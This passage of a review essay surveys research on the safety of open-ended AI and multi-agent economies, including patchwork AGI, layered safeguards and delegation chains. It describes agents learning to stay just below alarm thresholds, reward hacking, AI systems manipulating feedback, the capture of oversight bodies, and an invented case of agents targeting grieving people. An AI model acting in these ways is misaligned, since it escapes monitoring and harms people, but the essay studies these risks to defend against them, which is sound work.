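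Hughes and colleagues, writing four years later, divide the risks by how knowledge passes between people and AI:

- A system may invent things with dangerous uses or pursue a goal in unintended ways, especially if it can act directly in the world. They suggest borrowing methods from reinforcement learning that avoid dangerous states or penalise large side effects.
- People may stop understanding what it creates. Automated tools could help to interpret its workings, and developers could design systems that explain their discoveries.
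- People may be unable to guide it, because many open-ended systems have no clear objective to adjust. Human feedback could steer the search, and the system should alert people to unexpected artefacts that might matter.
- Society may adapt too slowly, so governments should be ready to change their rules quickly.

They also warn that parts which are safe separately may be unsafe together, a problem that becomes more important when many agents interact. On the second risk, they argue that safety and usefulness go together, because a system that people can no longer learn from is not open-ended for them. This gives developers a reason to keep people informed, but the reason is weaker when people can use a product without understanding it, such as code that passes its tests.

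### Whether safety has to come first

Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025) originally called for action to support the safe and responsible development of open-ended AI. In the 2026 version, they argue that safety must come before deployment. At one point they say that people must address the risks before further development, but later deny wanting to constrain development broadly. The most consistent reading is that they want a condition on deployment, strictest where failures would be severe or irreversible.

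Sheth and colleagues argue that improving any two of speed, novelty and safety makes the third worse. They assert this without deriving it, and some experiments suggest that the trade-off is looser. In a separate set of runs, Zhang and colleagues' fully tested programs ended up completely correct and still cut running costs by more than 43% on average, not counting the cost of testing. *AgentBreeder* describes an evolutionary search over teams of language models that raised safety scores by 79.4% on average without reducing capability. Neither study measured novelty, where the conflict should be sharpest. One of Sheth and colleagues' remedies is to keep exploration close to behaviours already known to be safe. If the permitted region is small and never grows, the system will presumably run out of new behaviours.

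Hughes and colleagues want research on safety and open-endedness to proceed side by side, because the right safeguards may depend on how a system works. *Beyond Fixed Representations* (2026) likewise calls for capability and safety work to proceed "together, not in sequence". Researchers could work this way and still release a system only when its safeguards work.

Some researchers expect open-endedness to improve safety. The thesis *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) argues that agents trained on an endless variety of challenges cope better with unfamiliar tasks. The abstract of Tim Rocktäschel's ICLR talk lists automated red-teaming, in which AI searches for another system's weaknesses, as one practical result of combining open-endedness with foundation models. In *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks*, Clune sees an opportunity to use open-ended algorithms to make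 AI development safer. Sheth and colleagues accept these benefits but reply that the same methods can produce failures that are harder to predict.

Edward Hughes gave a different reply in the 2025 talk on open-endedness. According to Air Street Press, he said that human societies already contain safe recursive intelligence, because education, institutions and norms shape each new generation. People aren't afraid of raising children, even though children may surpass them.

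The comparison shows that people can live with learners whose discoveries they can't predict. But children take many years to grow up, share most of their parents' basic needs and can't copy themselves. Institutions have had centuries to adjust to human abilities, and they still sometimes fail. AI systems may change much faster, so Hughes's reply depends on whether institutions can keep up with them.

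## Open-endedness among interacting agents

Osindero's most recent papers are about institutions for AI agents that trade, hire one another and follow shared rules. They relate to open-endedness because agents that interact can keep creating new problems that no one designed.

### How agents create problems for one another

Suppose two agents haggle over used laptops. The seller's agent notices that the buyer's agent raises its offer after two refusals, so it starts refusing twice. The buyer's agent then learns to leave after one refusal and try another seller. The seller's agent now has to keep buyers from leaving, a task nobody set. XLand's multiplayer games and AlphaGo's self-play work similarly, but within rules that people fixed. Agents in a market can also offer new goods and services.

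Interaction does not guarantee novelty, though. The two agents might settle on a price and stop changing. They might also cycle through the same strategies, as in rock-paper-scissors, so that an observer who had seen a few rounds could predict the rest. Novelty continues only if something keeps disrupting these patterns, such as new products, better models or new competitors. This is an inference from Hughes and colleagues' definition, which Osindero's papers on agents do not apply.

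In *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and five colleagues, including Osindero, come closest to making the argument. They describe systems of many agents as "deeply non-stationary", because each agent's behaviour can change how the others behave. They also expect agents to specialise, since a market that pays each agent for what it adds to a result gives it a reason to find a niche. But they use "open-ended" only in passing, for instance for a loop of scientific ideas and experiments, and do not apply it to the agent economy as a whole.

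In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Osindero, Nenad Tomašev and Matija Franklin say that existing ways of delegating tasks would probably fail in "open-ended agentic economies", a term they do not define. *Distributional AGI Safety*, which Osindero wrote with Tomašev, Franklin, Julian Jacobs and Sébastien Krier, does not use the term.

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) gives a fuller account of the mechanism, describing a loop in which specialisation frees up resources, the group uses them to grow, and the larger group has room for specialisms that were not viable before. Genewein and colleagues are unsure whether this loop will matter much for AI. Osindero did not write the report, but three of its fourteen authors, Franklin, Iason Gabriel and Joel Leibo, have written papers with him.

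### Agent economies

Tomašev and colleagues define a sandbox economy as a set of linked digital markets where AI agents transact with one another. They classify these economies by origin and permeability. An emergent economy arises as a side effect of people adopting agents, while an intentional one is designed. Permeability is how much events in the agent economy can affect the human economy, and vice versa. The table gives an invented example of each combination.

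| | Permeable | Impermeable |
|---|---|---|
| Emergent | Personal assistants book hotels with their users' money | Agents swap computing time among themselves because they cannot open bank accounts |
| Intentional | A regulated agent market has its own currency, which owners can exchange for ordinary money within limits | Researchers run a test market with play money |

Permeability is a matter of degree. A completely sealed agent economy would be useless to anyone outside it, while agents in an emergent economy that was completely permeable would just be taking part in the human economy.

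Tomašev and colleagues say the world is heading for an economy that is emergent and highly permeable. Companies are deploying agents quickly, and shared protocols already let agents talk to one another and use outside tools. No single company or government controls how permeable the economy will be, so limiting its permeability requires many of them to act together. The forecast is plausible, but they assume it from the start and do not measure how much agents trade.

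A permeable economy is dangerous because its failures can spread. In the "flash crash" of 2010, automated trading programs set off a sudden market collapse, and agents that negotiate about everything could cause similar trouble more widely. Inequality could also grow, because people with better agents tend to get better deals and can spend the gains on even better agents.

One proposed remedy is an auction based on the philosopher Ronald Dworkin's theory of fair distribution. Each user receives the same amount of a special currency, which their agent uses to bid for shared resources such as computing power or datasets. Suppose Ana's agent pays 70 of its 100 credits for a fast computing slot, and Ben's pays 60 for a dataset. The result passes Dworkin's envy test for fairness if neither user would prefer the other's purchase and leftover credits. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that a more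 capable agent may still bid more cleverly, and that people without agents would need some other protection.

They also suggest "mission economies", in which agents earn currency for progress on a public goal such as slowing climate change. This would direct the agents' inventiveness without telling them what to invent. But a badly chosen measure of progress would misdirect it, and they name reward hacking (scoring well without doing what the designer wanted) as a risk.

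For accountability, the paper proposes tamper-proof records of what agents do, digital credentials that certify their track records, and three tiers of oversight. AI overseers would monitor transactions as they happen and flag anything unusual. Automated adjudicators could then freeze an account while they gathered evidence, and human experts would decide the hardest cases. The authors want to test all this in small pilots first, such as managing a university campus's energy grid.

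The tiers would reserve human attention for the cases that need it. But the earlier argument that safety checks become outdated also applies to the AI overseers, because what counts as unusual will change as the agents adapt. Tomašev and colleagues partly accept this, saying that guardrails must allow for new adaptive behaviours in newly released systems.

### Patchwork AGI

*Distributional AGI Safety* discusses whether a network of agents could become generally intelligent before any single agent does. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that can perform any task humans routinely perform. The argument for this "patchwork" AGI is roughly as follows.

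1. Today's agents have uneven skills. A model may reason at PhD level on hard problems and make embarrassing mistakes on easy ones.
2. Developers give agents different tools and supporting software, so one agent's strengths can cover another's weaknesses.
3. For most tasks, a cheap specialist makes more economic sense than an expensive general model.
4. Shared protocols let agents find one another and pass tasks to whichever is best at them.
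5. The network as a whole may therefore reach general capability first.

This could happen gradually, or suddenly if somebody introduced a much better program for distributing the work. The network might include people who do one small job and know nothing about the rest. Because no laboratory would have set out to build it, perhaps nobody would notice.

The first premise has weakened since December 2025, when the paper said that most models could not complete software tasks longer than about three hours. In 2026, according to Genewein and colleagues, AI moved a 500,000-line program to another programming language in under two weeks. If single agents become general first, patchwork AGI will matter less as a route to general intelligence. The paper argues that people will need to govern groups of agents either way, and it proposes four layers of safeguards.

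| Layer | Purpose | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Market design | Make harmful collective behaviour difficult or costly | Controlled links to the outside world, fees for polluting shared data, automatic pauses |
| Baseline agent safety | Admit only reliable agents | Resistance to manipulation, a dependable way to stop each agent |
| Monitoring and oversight | Catch what the rules missed | Searches for clusters of agents that are becoming unusually capable, simulated attacks |
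| Regulation | Provide outside authority | Liability law, insurance, limits on how much power one group can gather |

Osindero and his four co-authors do not expect any one layer to be enough. They say the layers would protect well together if they failed for largely unrelated reasons. This condition is hard to meet, because many agents and AI overseers may run on the same few models, and a trick that works on one could work on the rest. *Intelligent AI Delegation* similarly warns that too little variety among agents makes their failures more likely to coincide.

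The authors acknowledge other difficulties. Safety checks take time and money, so reckless agents could undercut careful ones. Agents may learn to stay just below the level that triggers an alarm, which is why the authors suggest keeping some triggers secret. They also say many of the measures do not yet fully exist.

### One task, several agents

An invented task shows how a group can cause harm when every member passes its own check.

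1. A lender asks Agent A to find customers for roof-repair loans and to avoid vulnerable people.
2. A asks Agent B for a list of people whose houses have old roofs. It leaves out the instruction about vulnerable people, which seems to have nothing to do with roofs.
3. B finds 5,000 houses in public building records and hires Agent C to rank the owners by how likely they are to reply to a letter.
4. C finds that recently widowed people reply most often, identifies them from death notices and puts them first.
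5. A gives the top 200 names to Agent D, which writes each of them a friendly and accurate letter.

The lender has offered loans to 200 grieving people, which it had asked A to avoid. Yet B used public records, C ranked the owners accurately and D wrote nothing false. Someone checking A might notice the missing instruction, but only if they realised it mattered to a search for roofs. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026), which takes up the patchwork hypothesis, describes this general problem as a gap between verifying each agent and assuring the safety of the system.

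Some of the four layers would help here. A limit on C's role could keep it away from death notices, and a shared record would let investigators trace the letters back to C's ranking. An automatic pause would probably do nothing, because 200 letters is not an unusual number.

*Intelligent AI Delegation* explains why nobody in such a chain objects. People who accept an authority have a "zone of indifference", a range of instructions they carry out without much thought. For a current AI system, that range covers nearly everything its safety training does not forbid, so each agent in a long chain can pass on a misunderstanding like an "unthinking router". The paper proposes building agents that stop and ask when a request is technically allowed but doubtful in context. C, for example, might have asked whether the lender wanted to write to the recently bereaved.

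The paper also proposes that responsibility should pass back up the chain. B would monitor C and send A a signed report on C's work. A would not need to inspect C directly, but it would need good grounds to trust B's monitoring, such as certification by a third party. B could also give C only the permissions its task required. In the loan example, limiting C's permissions might well have prevented the harm. The report might not have, because B could truthfully certify that C had finished the ranking and that the ranking predicted replies well. The report would help only if it also covered the lender's original restriction.

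Another rule is that an agent should delegate a task only if somebody can verify the result precisely, and should split any task that is too vague to verify into smaller ones. This suits code, which people can test. But the paper gives open-ended research as an example of work that is hard to verify, so the rule is least useful where agents produce the most novel results. Splitting a task can also hide the purpose of the work, as it did with the roofs.

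It is also unclear who should pay for the harm. Tomašev and colleagues suggest treating a coordinated group of agents as a single accountable entity, much as the law treats a company. Unlike a company, though, a chain of agents may have no assets or registered address, and may exist for only an afternoon. *Distributional AGI Safety* suggests that agents deposit a bond before taking on high-stakes work and lose it if they act maliciously or negligently. It also recommends insurance, which seems to fit the loan example better because it is hard to say that any one agent was malicious or even negligent.

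### Norms that keep changing

Fixed rules will not suit agents and communities that keep changing. Osindero has co-written two papers on this with Joel Leibo and others. The earlier one, *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024), has fourteen authors. It describes norms as behaviour that a community sustains through shared patterns of approval and disapproval, and calls working out how to live together "an endless and ever-changing project". That resembles open-endedness, although the comparison is an inference.

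*Societal and technological progress* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) proposes continual adaptation as one of four principles for AI. Under this principle, a system should keep learning what is appropriate from people's approval and disapproval, instead of relying on what it learned before release. The paper's six authors say that its opinions are their own and not Google DeepMind's.

An adaptive norm can also change for the worse. The 2024 paper says that norms sometimes drift by accident and may shift with the power and size of the groups that prefer them. If agents come to supply much of the approval and disapproval, norms could drift towards whatever suits agents. The previous section gave a small example of misleading feedback, in which a customer-service agent learned to associate refunds with good ratings.

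In the 2025 paper, Leibo and colleagues address the worry that powerful AI systems might manipulate or ignore the feedback. They argue that people should build decentralised feedback mechanisms that grow stronger when somebody tries to manipulate them, rather than abandon feedback for a single true objective. Spreading authority makes it harder for one group to capture all of it, but it is unclear whether anyone can build a mechanism that gains strength from attacks.

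The reply is also in some tension with *Distributional AGI Safety*, which proposes a central directory of agents and other shared safety infrastructure. That paper acknowledges that powerful people, or a patchwork AGI itself, could capture these central bodies and use them as weapons. It calls for governors who remain accountable and incorruptible, but leaves open how to ensure that.

### Whether groups of agents outperform single ones

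The patchwork hypothesis depends on groups of agents being able to do things that their members cannot. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) ran the most useful test in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, a study Osindero did not work on. They compared single agents with four kinds of group on six benchmarks, in 260 configurations, and gave each the same tools, instructions and computing budget.

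The results depended heavily on the task. On financial analysis, which divides neatly into parts, a group with a central coordinator did 80.8% better than a single agent. On a planning task in which each step depends on the last, every kind of group did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent. Agents in a group have to compress what they know into messages, which leaves less of a fixed budget for the task.

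Two other findings bear on the hypothesis. Once a single agent got more than about 45% of a task right, adding agents tended to make results worse. Groups of independent agents amplified errors in individual steps by a factor of 17.2, while a coordinator that checked the work limited this to a factor of 4.4. The main example in *Distributional AGI Safety*, a financial report that four agents write together under a coordinator, happens to combine the kind of task and the kind of group that did best.

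These results count against the idea that more agents are always better, but they are weaker evidence against patchwork AGI. A network could give planning tasks to a single agent and split up only the tasks that benefit from it. Kim and colleagues predicted the best arrangement for 87% of held-out configurations, so sorting tasks this way looks feasible. They also gave every configuration the same tools, while the patchwork hypothesis relies on agents having different ones. A fairer test would compare a varied network with its best single member across a much wider range of tasks.

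Adding agents to a group does not make up for a lack of variety among them. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) cites several studies in which the gains levelled off or reversed as groups grew. Explanations include duplicated work, too little diversity and growing coordination overhead.

Genewein and colleagues are cautious for a similar reason. They treat groups of agents as one of four possible routes from AGI to superintelligence, a later step than the patchwork hypothesis describes. But they observe that specialisation in today's groups is often superficial, because the "specialists" are copies of one general model with different instructions. Such groups are mostly faster because they work in parallel, but a patchwork AGI would need members that can do different things. Incidents involving several AI agents in 2026 provide little evidence about whether a group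 could form such an AGI, because a group can do damage without being generally capable.
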